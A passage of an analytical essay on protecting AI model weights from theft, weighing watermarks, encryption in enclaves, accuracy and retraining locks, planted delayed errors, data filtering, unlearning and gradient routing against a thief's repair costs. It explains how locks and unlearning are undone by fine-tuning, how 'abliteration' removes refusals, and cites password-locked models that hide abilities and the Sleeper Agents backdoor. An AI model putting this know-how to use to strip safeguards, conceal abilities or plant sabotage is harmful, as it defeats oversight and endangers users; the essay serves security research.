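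Even when a fingerprint survives, a match may not prove much. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes a way to train one model to pass for another, which fooled four checking methods across three families of models, though not at frontier scale. The obvious user is a company that charges for an expensive model and secretly runs a cheap one. But if resemblance can be faked, an accused thief can also dispute a match more easily.

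### What a mark takes from the thief

A watermark or fingerprint makes a stolen model less valuable to a thief who sells it or openly builds a product on it, because the owner may recognise the copy and be able to prove its origin. If the chance of this is r and the thief would then lose L, the mark lowers the copy's expected value by rL. For private use, r is close to zero, because the owner never sees the weights or the model's outputs.

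The rival firm in the earlier example values an intact copy at $200 million and gives up if a stolen copy is worth less than $50 million. To deter the firm, rL must exceed $150 million. If the chance of recognition is 50%, exposure must cost the firm more than $300 million. Withdrawing the product halfway through its six months of advantage would cost $100 million, so lawsuits, sanctions and lost customers would have to cost it more than $200 million. The firm can also avoid exposure by studying the copy in private and never releasing it. If private study alone is worth more than $50 million to the firm, no mark will deter the theft.

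A state that runs the model inside an intelligence agency has no product to withdraw and doesn't need to worry about being taken to court. The same is true of a criminal who uses the model to write attacks and doesn't share the file. A criminal who sells the file might get less for a marked copy, but only from buyers who plan to use it publicly.

Recognising a stolen copy can also be useful in other ways. Brown and colleagues point out that a company could learn when and where the theft occurred, strengthen its safeguards and pursue legal remedies. This ought to worry insiders in particular. An employee who publishes the weights anonymously has no product to lose, but a watermark that records which server the copy came from and when shortens the list of suspects, and he probably lives within the courts' jurisdiction. In Becker's terms, the watermark raises the probability of conviction, although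 it identifies only the source of the copy, not the thief.

Attribution might also put pressure on foreign companies that receive a copy from their government. Other governments could sanction them, and customers abroad might leave. In 2026, US agencies publicly named six Chinese companies they accused of distillation, so a similar accusation over stolen weights is plausible. The pressure would be weaker on a company that sells mainly at home. Sanctions would also need convincing evidence, and the risk of forgery and coincidence makes that harder to provide.

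### Three copied models

Only one of the three best-known cases involved weights that the owner had tried to keep private. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. It was the Mistral model mentioned earlier, which the company had shared privately with early-access users. Mistral permanently lost control of the weights. Accounts of the leak often describe the copy as watermarked, but if it was, the mark didn't prevent the leak. The uploader was giving the model away under a false name, so he had no sales to lose when people recognized it, and no penalty against him is publicly known. Marking each early-access user's copy differently could at least have shown whose copy had leaked.

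In another case from 2024, the makers of Llama3-V built it from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model, without giving proper credit. According to Nasery and colleagues, outsiders probed Llama3-V's behaviour for signs of its origin, and the scrutiny eventually led to its withdrawal. This was uncredited copying, not theft, since anyone could download the original. The makers lost their release and presumably some reputation. Exposure probably worked so well because a team that publishes a free model mostly wants recognition.

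The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was less conclusive. Four days after Huawei published the model on 30 June 2025, a little-known group called HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), the paper that made the accusation, relied on an inherent fingerprint that nobody had added. The group measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, the parts that relate words to one another, and compared how this spread changes from the first layer to the last in different models. The correlation between Pangu and Qwen, averaged over four types of matrix, was 0.927, while most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

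Huawei's research lab denied the claim the next day and said it had developed and trained the model independently (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, TMTPost, 2025). Huawei said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). That could explain the notice, which shows at most that Huawei reused code, not whether it copied the weights.

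Later evidence weakened the main argument by showing that a score like Pangu's is not enough to establish copying. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) calculated the same kind of correlation for 27 pairs of models from unrelated developers. Five pairs scored above 0.927, and the highest reached 0.956. But Yoon and colleagues had also found close matches in other parts of the two models, and Chen and colleagues did not test Pangu, so the 2026 results don't clear Huawei.

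If the accusation were true, this would be another case of copying an open model, and Alibaba would have lost credit but no secret. The visible harm to Huawei was embarrassment. An anonymous employee added to it by alleging that the company had used other developers' models, according to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*. DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* reported that the controversy resurfaced when the lab's director left after nearly nine years at the company, but there is no evidence that he left because of it. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found that an archived copy was still available.

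## Corrupted and locked weights

Watermarking does little to deter a thief who keeps the stolen copy private, because the copy works as well as the original. A developer can also make the file work badly, or not at all, without something stored elsewhere. How much value this removes depends on how much it costs the thief to repair the file, and on whether he steals that version or a working one.

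### Encrypted weights

Encryption scrambles the weights so that they look like random bytes without the key. As long as the cipher holds, a stolen copy is worthless without the key, and fine-tuning can't repair it because the scrambled numbers carry no usable trace of what the model learned. A thief therefore needs the key as well as the weights. A key for the common AES-256 cipher takes up 32 bytes, small enough to keep in a special chip, while frontier weights take up terabytes.

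Computers can calculate directly on encrypted numbers, but far too slowly for a large model, so something has to decrypt the weights before use. Protected hardware keeps this step out of an intruder's sight, roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate key server.
2. A machine that is about to run the model sets up an enclave, an area whose memory the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read.
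3. The enclave sends the key server a signed report of its hardware and software.
4. The key server checks the report against a list of approved versions and, if it matches, sends the key over an encrypted connection.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model. Requests go in and answers come out, but the weights stay inside.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models in enclaves on Google's own chips. Nvidia's H100 chip has a similar protected mode.

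On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights sit in readable memory while the model runs, so an intruder who controls the machine can copy them without decrypting the file. An enclave prevents this unless it has a flaw or someone gets a tampered program onto the approved list. An insider who can approve software could approve a version that writes the weights to disk. Attackers could also target the key server. Wang and colleagues point out that enclaves secure the place where the model runs, so they don't protect a working copy that someone has exported to a customer's machine.

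A thief who has only the encrypted file can keep it and hope to get the key later. Most thieves would gain little by waiting, since free models would probably overtake a general assistant within months. A state might still wait if the file held an unreleased model with an ability that nobody was likely to publish.

### Locks that ruin accuracy without a key

A locked model still loads and runs, but it gives bad answers unless the user supplies a key. Researchers have tested such locks mostly on image classifiers, which companies often install on customers' devices, where an attacker may be able to read the model file.

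Deep-Lock, which Alam and colleagues published in 2020, encrypts each weight separately, using keys derived from one master key. In tests on small image classifiers, predictions made with the wrong key were no better than random guesses. The models worked normally with the right key, but decrypting the weights more than doubled the time needed for each prediction. The owner could change the key without retraining the model.

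Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ModelLock*, put the key in the input instead. They used an image-editing model to redraw 95% of the training pictures in a style such as oil pastel and kept their correct labels. They left the other 5% unedited and gave them wrong labels. A classifier trained on this mixture recognises objects only in pictures redrawn in the same way. The key consists of the editing model, its settings and the phrase used to instruct it ("with oil pastel"). Across several classifiers and five sets of pictures, average accuracy was about 94% with ordinary training, 6% when locked and 92% with the key. The lock worked less well on chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the locked models still scored 0.62 and 0.70, compared with 0.84 for unlocked ones.

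Thieves could undo much of the damage by guessing. On pet photographs, the right phrase gave about 92% accuracy, and other phrases still gave 63% on average, presumably because any redrawing brought the pictures closer to what the model had learned. Accuracy from guessing fell to 6% when Gao and colleagues customised the editing model in a way the attacker couldn't copy. But an attacker who had ten of the redrawn pictures and asked GPT-4V to suggest phrases that might have produced them still reached 37%.

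Sutton and colleagues build a lock from the same hidden detector that they use for staining. They add a disruptor, which in the simplest version replaces the constants in the model's final layer with random numbers. To unlock the model, the owner's software pastes a small patterned patch into the corner of each image. The detector responds to the patch with a signal that travels through the network and cancels the random numbers. Models unlocked this way performed close to the originals. Because no retraining is needed, the owner can give every customer a different lock and replace any lock whose patch has leaked.

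Removing the detector doesn't help a thief, because the disruptor then stays on permanently, but replacing the disruptor might. A standard classifier for the ImageNet picture collection chooses among 1,000 answers, so the simplest lock overwrites only 1,000 constants. A thief who guessed where the damage was could probably estimate replacements from a modest number of labelled pictures. Sutton and colleagues recommend using several detectors and disruptors and disguising them. They also expect the lock to survive fine-tuning, but their proof assumes that fine-tuning barely changes the detector's response, and a thief trying to break the lock has no reason to keep the changes small.

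Wang and colleagues' lock, AdaLoc, removes the most influential part of the network. In each layer it ranks the artificial neurons by the total size of their weights, cuts out the top 5% and stores them as the key. Putting them back restores the model. The damage compounds from layer to layer. In a simplified network with L layers, removing a share α of the weights from each one shrinks the main term in the researchers' upper limit on how much the output can vary to at most

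(1 − α)^L

of its original size. With α at 5% and 100 layers, this is 0.6%, so the network gives almost the same answer whatever the input.

AdaLoc is designed mainly to keep working after the owner updates the model. The owner trains only the key weights on the new task, so the rest of the network doesn't adapt to work without them. Wang and colleagues compared AdaLoc with three older locks, AdvParams, NNSplitter and CoreLocker, by locking a classifier for handwritten digits and then training it for three other tasks.

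| New task | AdaLoc with key | AdaLoc without key | AdaLoc after attempted repair | Older locks without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 10 classes | 92.6% | 10.0% | 28.3% | 81.7–90.3% |
| Objects and animals, 10 classes | 91.3% | 10.0% | 26.6% | 80.1–93.4% |
| Objects and animals, 100 classes | 88.9% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 76.3–87.0% |

The older locks failed when the owner updated the locked network, because training it on a new task also made it work without the key. A thief with enough data could deliberately remove the lock the same way.

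AdaLoc's resistance to repair looks much better, but the test may have been too easy to pass. The attacker fine-tuned the locked copy on up to 20% of the training data. For the clothing task that is 12,000 labelled pictures, enough to train a new classifier to an accuracy far above the 28% the repaired copy reached. Either the researchers could have attempted the repair more skilfully, or the locked copy was a worse starting point than random weights. In both cases, 28% is a poor guide to what a thief could achieve. Wang and colleagues also cite an estimate that reconstructing a network's weights could take a supercomputer millions of years, but a thief can use any weights that work, not just the original ones. The researchers ran no new tests of other attacks, such as distillation, and rely on an earlier analysis of CoreLocker.

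Training a frontier language model is expensive, so a lock that cost as much to break as training a new model would be extremely valuable. These experiments were on a much smaller scale. AdaLoc locked BERT, an early language model, reducing its accuracy at sorting news articles into four categories from 87% to 25%, the level of guessing. But that task is much simpler than the ones for which anyone would steal a frontier model.

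A developer that runs its models only in its own data centres has little reason to prefer such a lock to encryption. AdaLoc's key would be about 100 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model, and it has to be in memory whenever the model runs. The lock's advantage is that an enclave has to hold only the key, which is 5% of the model, while the rest can stay in ordinary memory. However, an intruder who could record the enclave's inputs and outputs might be able to train a substitute for the key.

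### Password-locked language models

The simplest key for a language model is a password in the prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to use their full ability when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They wanted to know whether safety testers could bring out a model's hidden abilities, which a thief with a locked copy would also have to do.

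Fine-tuning usually restored the full locked ability without the password, often with only a few good examples of the task. Training on one task also unlocked others, even some that the researchers had locked with different passwords. When the researchers had no examples but could score the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, often worked too.

The likely reason is that the ability was still in the weights, and the model had learned only a superficial rule about when to use it. Data filtering and unlearning, by contrast, try to remove the ability itself. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may be less reliable when nobody can supply good examples, such as when the model is better at the task than any human. A thief who stole a model for such an ability might find it harder to unlock. But examples are easy to find for most of what a criminal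 or rival firm wants, so the repair cost R in the earlier formula would be tiny compared with the value of the model.

### Locks against retraining

A developer can also leave the model's answers intact but make the weights expensive to retrain. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) describes DLR-Lock, a lock of this kind developed at Apple. It is designed for companies that publish a model's weights but don't want other people to adapt them.

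They measure the strength of such a lock by a locking factor, κ (kappa). Let C be the number of GPU-hours that the cheapest method needs to bring a model up to performance p on a new task. The lock has strength κ if

C(locked model, p) ≥ κ × C(unlocked model, p)

for every task and every p. The cost includes any failed attempts along the way, and the attacker knows exactly how the lock works. The locked model also has to remain nearly as good as the original at everything.

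Simple ways of making weights hard to retrain are easy to undo. In many networks, a developer can divide the weights of one layer by 100 and multiply those of the next by 100 without changing any answer. The imbalance disrupts ordinary training, but an attacker can measure the layers and rebalance them with almost no computation. A developer could instead train the model to resist further training, but this relies on the same process the lock is meant to obstruct. Sakamoto and colleagues tried it on a tiny network, with 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. No run produced weights that scored high on their rough indicators of resistance and still gave the original answers, although such weights exist.

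DLR-Lock exploits a difference between running a network and training it. To run a network, a computer calculates each layer's outputs, called activations, passes them to the next layer and discards them. To train one, it must also work backwards from the error in the final answer to find how each weight contributed. This backward pass needs the activations from every layer, so the computer has to store them all or calculate them again. A network with many layers can therefore run with little memory and computation but need much more of one or the other to train, even if it has no more weights than a shallower network.

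Sakamoto and colleagues applied the lock to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The model has 28 blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The researchers replaced each feed-forward part with a chain of 141 thin layers that had about as many weights in total. They trained each chain to imitate the part it replaced, then trained all the chains together to match the original model's outputs.

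The locked model has 28 × 141 = 3,948 thin layers, and training has to store at least 1,024 numbers per token for each one. With the researchers' batches of 8,192 tokens, the chains of thin layers alone need about 66 gigabytes at two bytes per number. An H100 chip with 80 gigabytes ran out of memory even when the researchers froze the chains and trained only a small add-on to the attention parts, because the error signal still had to pass back through every layer.

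They then fine-tuned the locked and unlocked models on Wikipedia articles and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The locked model never reached the unlocked model's best loss. To reach its own best loss, it needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the unlocked model needed to reach that level. It also needed a third more computation per token, because it had to recalculate activations that didn't fit in memory. Together, these mean the locked model needed at least 6.4 times as much computation. In unoptimised code, it took 109 times as many GPU-hours, which overstates what a skilled attacker would need. Larger models, and models the researchers had trained themselves, gave different results on the same text.

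| Model | Minimum increase in computation | Increase in GPU-hours, unoptimised code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.4 times | 109 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.3 times | 189 times |
| Researchers' own, 0.6 billion weights | 3.3 times | 62 times |
| Researchers' own, 1.7 billion weights | 4.2 times | 48 times |
| Researchers' own, 8 billion weights | 3.1 times | 40 times |

Locking hindered the attacker less on some tasks. When the task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, the locked and unlocked models reached 90% accuracy after about the same number of training steps. Training the locked model still took 15 to 29 times as long, but only because each step was slower. Since κ has to hold for every task, the weakest result matters most.

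The gap in loss seems to come from a mismatch between the new parts and standard training methods, rather than from the depth of those parts, as the design would suggest. When the researchers replaced each feed-forward part with a single wide layer instead of a deep chain, fine-tuning levelled off at about the same loss. The depth does make each training step slower. Someone might find a training method that suits the new parts better, which would shrink the 4.8.

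#### What the lock costs the developer

Locking made Qwen3-0.6B worse for everyone. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, its score fell from 40.3% to 36.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the model lost nearly a quarter of its margin over chance. The 8-billion-weight version fell from 73.0% to 58.1%, losing almost a third of its margin.

Sakamoto and colleagues attribute this drop to training the replacement parts too little and to lacking Alibaba's original training data. Both explanations are plausible. With three times as much second-stage training, the small model predicted Wikipedia text as well as the original, and the models the researchers trained themselves lost less on most tests. But those models scored close to chance on MMLU even before locking, so they can't show whether a developer with the right data would avoid the loss of knowledge. A frontier company could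 hardly accept a drop like the larger one, because it might erase the company's lead over free models.

The locked model is also slower to run. With specially written code, the 8-billion-weight version took 1.22 times as long to process a prompt of 32,768 tokens, and up to 2.35 times as long with shorter ones. A developer can reduce the slowdown to a few per cent by using shallower chains, but these also slow an attacker's training less. If the developer kept its fast code apart from the weights, a thief would have to write his own or run a slower copy.

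#### What the lock costs a thief

A thief who only wants to run the copy loses only the quality and speed that paying customers also lose. Such thieves include a criminal who is happy with the model as it is and a state that wants to use it as an analyst. A rival laboratory could also distil a new, unlocked model from the locked copy's answers. Sakamoto and colleagues accept that no lock can stop an attacker who has the resources to do that.

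The lock raises costs for thieves who want to adapt the model, but fine-tuning is so cheap that even multiplying its cost many times may not deter them. If the criminal in the earlier example needs $10,000 of fine-tuning to make the model useful to his buyers, a κ of 6.4 adds $54,000 to his costs. A κ of 109 adds about $1.1 million, but deterring him takes more than $2 million.

The lock also might not keep a thief from stripping the model's safeguards. DLR-Lock would slow down retraining the model to stop it refusing requests. But the usual way to make an "abliterated" model is to find a pattern in the activations that accompanies refusals and subtract it from the weights. Finding the pattern requires running the model, not training it, so the lock might make little difference.

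A thief who plans to adapt the model many times can permanently remove the lock by running the procedure in reverse, training ordinary feed-forward parts to imitate the chains. The smallest run that came close to the best result took 7.5 × 10^18 operations, slightly more than the 6.3 × 10^18 that the researchers used to apply the lock. That is about 50 times the compute of one ordinary fine-tuning run, but still little in absolute terms. An H100 performing 400 trillion operations a second would finish in a little over five hours.

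A frontier model would cost far more to unlock. The reverse run on the small model took about a fifth of the computation that a common rule of thumb recommends for training a model of its size from scratch. If the same fraction held for a model that cost $200 million to train, removing the lock would cost $40 million, still well short of the $150 million needed to deter the rival firm. This crude extrapolation from a very small model may be too low, because the recovered model was still improving when the researchers stopped, and recovery was less efficient when they used different text from the text used to lock the model. But thieves could share the unlocked copy, so only one of them would have to pay.

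### Hidden and delayed errors

A developer could let a stolen copy appear to work normally, rather than disable it, but plant errors that occur only under certain conditions. The errors might begin after a particular date, affect only long programming jobs, or occur whenever a request lacks a signal that the developer's own servers add. A thief who knew this was possible would have to doubt everything the copy produced.

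Even rare errors could do a lot of damage in long tasks. If a planted fault spoils one step in 1,000, someone who asks single questions will seldom encounter it, but an AI agent that needs 1,000 steps to finish a job will hit at least one fault 63% of the time. The thief would struggle to confirm the sabotage because intact models also make mistakes. If the intact model gets 5% of test questions wrong and the spoiled copy gets 5.1% wrong, the thief would have to ask each one about 750,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

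A thief might not need to know whether his copy is corrupted. He could check important results with a free model, or test any code before using it, and accept the extra work. He could also fine-tune the copy to try to remove any corruption. The password experiments suggest that this might work, but *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that standard safety training did not reliably remove a hidden fault. The researchers had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The results may differ because a thief with a password-locked model knows which ability is missing and can train for it directly, whereas someone who doesn't know what triggers a fault can't easily train the model in the conditions where it appears.

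The main objection to planted errors is the danger to legitimate users. If the fault misfires once in a million requests, a service that handles a billion requests a day will give 1,000 deliberately wrong answers daily. Proving that the rate is even that low would be hard. Under the test-based guarantee that Sutton and colleagues derived for their detectors, even a million tests without a misfire could not rule out 2.4 million wrong answers a day in that service. Customers who learned of the scheme could reasonably wonder whether any mistake was intentional. Training a model to sabotage some users might also affect how it treats others.

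Planted errors could also harm people who had nothing to do with the theft, such as patients, if a thief builds a medical product on the stolen weights. A developer could limit the harm by planting errors that only waste time, such as code that won't run, but these are easier to notice.

Nobody knows whether corrupting or locking weights would deter thieves, because there is no public record of how a thief reacts to a stolen copy that doesn't work properly. The closest precedent is probably delayed copy protection in computer games. To try the idea without putting customers at risk, a developer could plant errors only in decoy copies that customers never use, but this would work only if the thief took a decoy.

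### Which copy the thief takes

Locking a model doesn't help if a thief steals an unlocked copy, and developers have many of those. They save checkpoints throughout training and keep a finished master. Their researchers and safety testers work with further copies, which they must be able to read and retrain easily. With DLR-Lock, the developer needs the unlocked original to train the replacement parts and will want it again for the next version, since the locked model is hard for its owner to retrain too.

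Thieves will therefore compare the copies and go for the one that promises the most. Suppose that every copy serving customers is locked and worthless to a thief, while one master copy is intact, and that an attempt on the master costs the same K as before. The thief will try for the master if his chance of success, s, is greater than K/V. For the three thieves in the earlier example, the developer has to keep that chance below these levels:

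| Thief | Original chance of success | Chance on the master must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal seller | 10% | 6% |
| Rival firm | 20% | 5% |
| State | 50% | 1% |

Locking the serving copies therefore means that a developer has to guard a few machines instead of thousands. The developer can keep a master copy offline or behind far stricter controls than would be practical for a busy service. But deterrence still depends on ordinary security around the master, and keeping a state's chances of stealing it below 1% is a very demanding standard.

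Early checkpoints need the same care as the finished model. They are less capable, but criminals may prefer them because developers usually add safeguards late in training. Encryption suits checkpoints well, since most are in storage and nobody needs to run them. A developer can encrypt each one under its own key, or delete those it no longer needs. The copies researchers are working on remain exposed, especially to insiders who are allowed to use them.

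The leaks of Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu model, described earlier, probably both came through people or organisations with permission to use the model, who would also have had the key to any lock. An enclave that let Mistral's early-access users run the model without being able to copy it might have prevented the Miqu leak. But Meta had given LLaMA to researchers to study and modify, which required access to the weights themselves.

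## Removing capabilities from the weights

A developer can also try to keep an ability out of the weights, whereas a lock leaves it in. The developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns the ability, try to erase it after training (unlearning), or train the model so that the ability sits in a separate part of the network, which the developer can then delete or store elsewhere. A thief who takes such a copy has to teach the model the missing ability or supply it in some other way.

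### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, trying to keep out knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used another model to list telltale terms, such as "pathogen". Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. In a looser version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents during the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

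The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology related to weapons. Someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46% on it, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also had the models rate each answer on its own, and the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss of ability outside biology. However, even the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the full test, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on a model that would otherwise score much higher.

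O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of biology papers they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

This is a large improvement, but a thief can overcome it for very little money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such fine-tuning run at about $50 if the attacker already has suitable documents. The researchers also ran their own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting them and barely affected predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning the largest model, which has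 3 billion weights, on the missing proteins restored its performance for $47 to $79.

Filtering individual words and phrases out of training data removes more of a capability than filtering out whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Removing words and phrases also made the model slightly worse at biology, but not at other subjects.

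In their review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science but less well for niche topics or simple tendencies such as rudeness. They also cite a test on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective.

### Unlearning after training

Filtering training data doesn't work on a model that has already been trained. The usual alternative is unlearning, and researchers often compare other methods against one called RMU. RMU trains the model on hazardous text until its internal activations for that text point in a random direction, while keeping its activations for ordinary text much the same.

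In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5, a recent open-weight model from Alibaba with 35 billion weights. Its score on WMDP-Bio fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, while its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, stayed at 82.4%. They then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of general instructions, after removing the life-science material. Its WMDP-Bio score rose to 78.3%, recovering seven-eighths of the loss. On a similar test about hacking, the model recovered a little under half of the loss.

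A thief might therefore undo the unlearning by accident while adapting the model for something else. A deliberate attempt can take much less training. None of the methods tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning. The same experiments showed that an owner can repeat the removal with little compute after each round of fine-tuning, which helps a company that still controls its model but does not protect a stolen copy.

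Some unlearned models appear to resist relearning because unlearning wrecked their general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared 11 altered versions of a Llama model and found that some recovered little for this reason. Such a model would be of little use to the owner's customers as well as to a thief.

### Putting an ability in a separable part

A developer can also control where in the network an ability develops. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea of letting chosen training data change only chosen weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined it in a project for Anthropic's fellows programme. They trained a small language model, with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology:

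1. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology: one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 feed-forward neurons.
2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, training could change only the reserved part.
3. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.
4. For the remaining articles, they trained the whole network as usual.
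5. At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The model needed about 5% to 6% more computation than an ordinary one to reach the same general ability. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering. That is about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original Wikipedia data.

Mislabelled documents weaken this method less than they weaken filtering. In a separate test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. The part of the network they kept learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 1 million tokens. Once the reserved part had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed that part.

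Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to finished models. One was Qwen3.5, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small sub-networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. The researchers added eight new experts to the 256 in each layer, trained the hazardous knowledge into the new ones and then deleted those. They used RMU to remove the hazardous knowledge that remained. The model's score fell to 32.4% on WMDP-Bio and from 82.4% to 77.2% on MMLU. Across the three models they tested, more than half of the drop in MMLU came from ten biology and health subjects.

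They report that the hazardous score rose to only 42.8% after fine-tuning, but in that test the developer fine-tunes the complete model before deleting the experts. A thief would have a copy with the experts already deleted. When the researchers fine-tuned that copy, its score rose to 63.0%. Deleting the experts without the clean-up had left the score at 62.9%, so fine-tuning seems to have undone the clean-up and little else. Much of the hazardous knowledge had evidently stayed in the rest of the network.

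### Why missing knowledge is harder to recover

Unlearning, like a password lock, mostly leaves the knowledge in the weights, and fine-tuning on almost any subject may bring it back. This is why Qwen3.5 regained its biology knowledge after fine-tuning on data that contained no life science.

A model that was never trained on text about a pathogen can't learn the facts from text about something else. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on general Wikipedia articles, and the models' knowledge of hazardous biology didn't improve. The same fine-tuning quickly defeated the safeguards they had added to other models after training. To repair a filtered model, a thief has to find the missing material and train on enough of it. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing their finer filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning method RMU, but undoing ordinary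 document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

A developer can use distillation to remove more of the knowledge that unlearning leaves in a model's weights. The method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) starts with a model that has been through unlearning, adds random noise to the weights of a copy, then trains the copy to imitate the original. The copy relearns the capabilities that appear in the original's outputs, but not the ones that unlearning suppressed. With more noise, the removal lasts longer but the retraining takes more compute.

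One recent experiment casts doubt on how much filtering achieves by itself. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model with 1 billion weights. The model then needed to train on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Applying RMU as well raised this to 150,000 tokens. Interrupting the original training every 50 steps to make the model slightly worse at medical text raised it to 2.09 million, which is still only about 0.01% of the tokens used in that training. The test probably understates how long a model takes to relearn medicine itself, because predicting medical papers depends partly on picking up their style, which a model can do quickly.

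These costs would be higher for a frontier model, but perhaps not high enough to deter theft. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. For the largest protein model, repair took roughly 0.25% to 0.4% of the training computation, as estimated by a common rule of thumb. If the same shares applied to a model that cost $200 million to train, repair would cost between $110,000 and $850,000, less than the $2 million needed to deter the criminal in the earlier example. It is unclear whether the share rises or falls as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose, but they trained every size of model on the same amount of data. Rathi and Radford found that it fell.

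The thief also has to gather the material for retraining. Much of it is public, but sorting it takes expertise. A developer that filters its training data has already done this sorting, and the documents it rejected would be well suited to restoring the removed capability. The developer should delete them or keep them well away from the weights.

### Supplying the facts from outside

A thief may be able to supply the missing information in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and gave their models, with each question, the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, but adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects, made them much worse at using the summaries. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned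 the model and supplied the text. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to have the same weakness.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up the facts could also read them without a model, so the model may add little. This is more reassuring for simple questions than for long projects, because a frontier model given hundreds of papers might combine them into a plan that the thief couldn't have produced alone. An expert who knows which papers to supply would therefore lose less from filtering than a novice who depends on the model to know what matters.

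### What different thieves lose

A terrorist group might want a model only for help with biological weapons. If the developer has thoroughly removed that knowledge, the stolen copy lacks nearly everything the group wanted. The group would still have a strong general model, but it would have to retrain the model or supply it with papers on the subject, which it could also do with a free open-weight model.

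A rival firm that wants a general coding or research model loses almost nothing. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did as well as the unfiltered one outside biology, and the 5-point drop in Qwen3.5's MMLU score came largely from subjects that don't matter to a software company. To deter the firm in the earlier example, the developer would have to remove more than 75% of the copy's value, including the coding and reasoning abilities that make it better than a free model. Customers pay for those same abilities, so the developer would lose a similar share of what it can charge for.

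Removing hacking skills may also make a model less useful for defense, because security teams use much the same knowledge to find and fix flaws as criminals use to exploit them. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can limit criminal use without limiting defensive use. When Jin and colleagues removed hacking knowledge from Qwen3.5, its score on the hacking test fell from 57.6% to 28.2%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points. But none of their general tests measured programming, so the loss to ordinary customers could be larger than the MMLU result suggests. The same procedure cut the school mathematics score of Google's Gemma 4 from 71.4% to 53.6%, although further training brought it back to 69.9%.

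### Serving a weaker model and guarding the complete one

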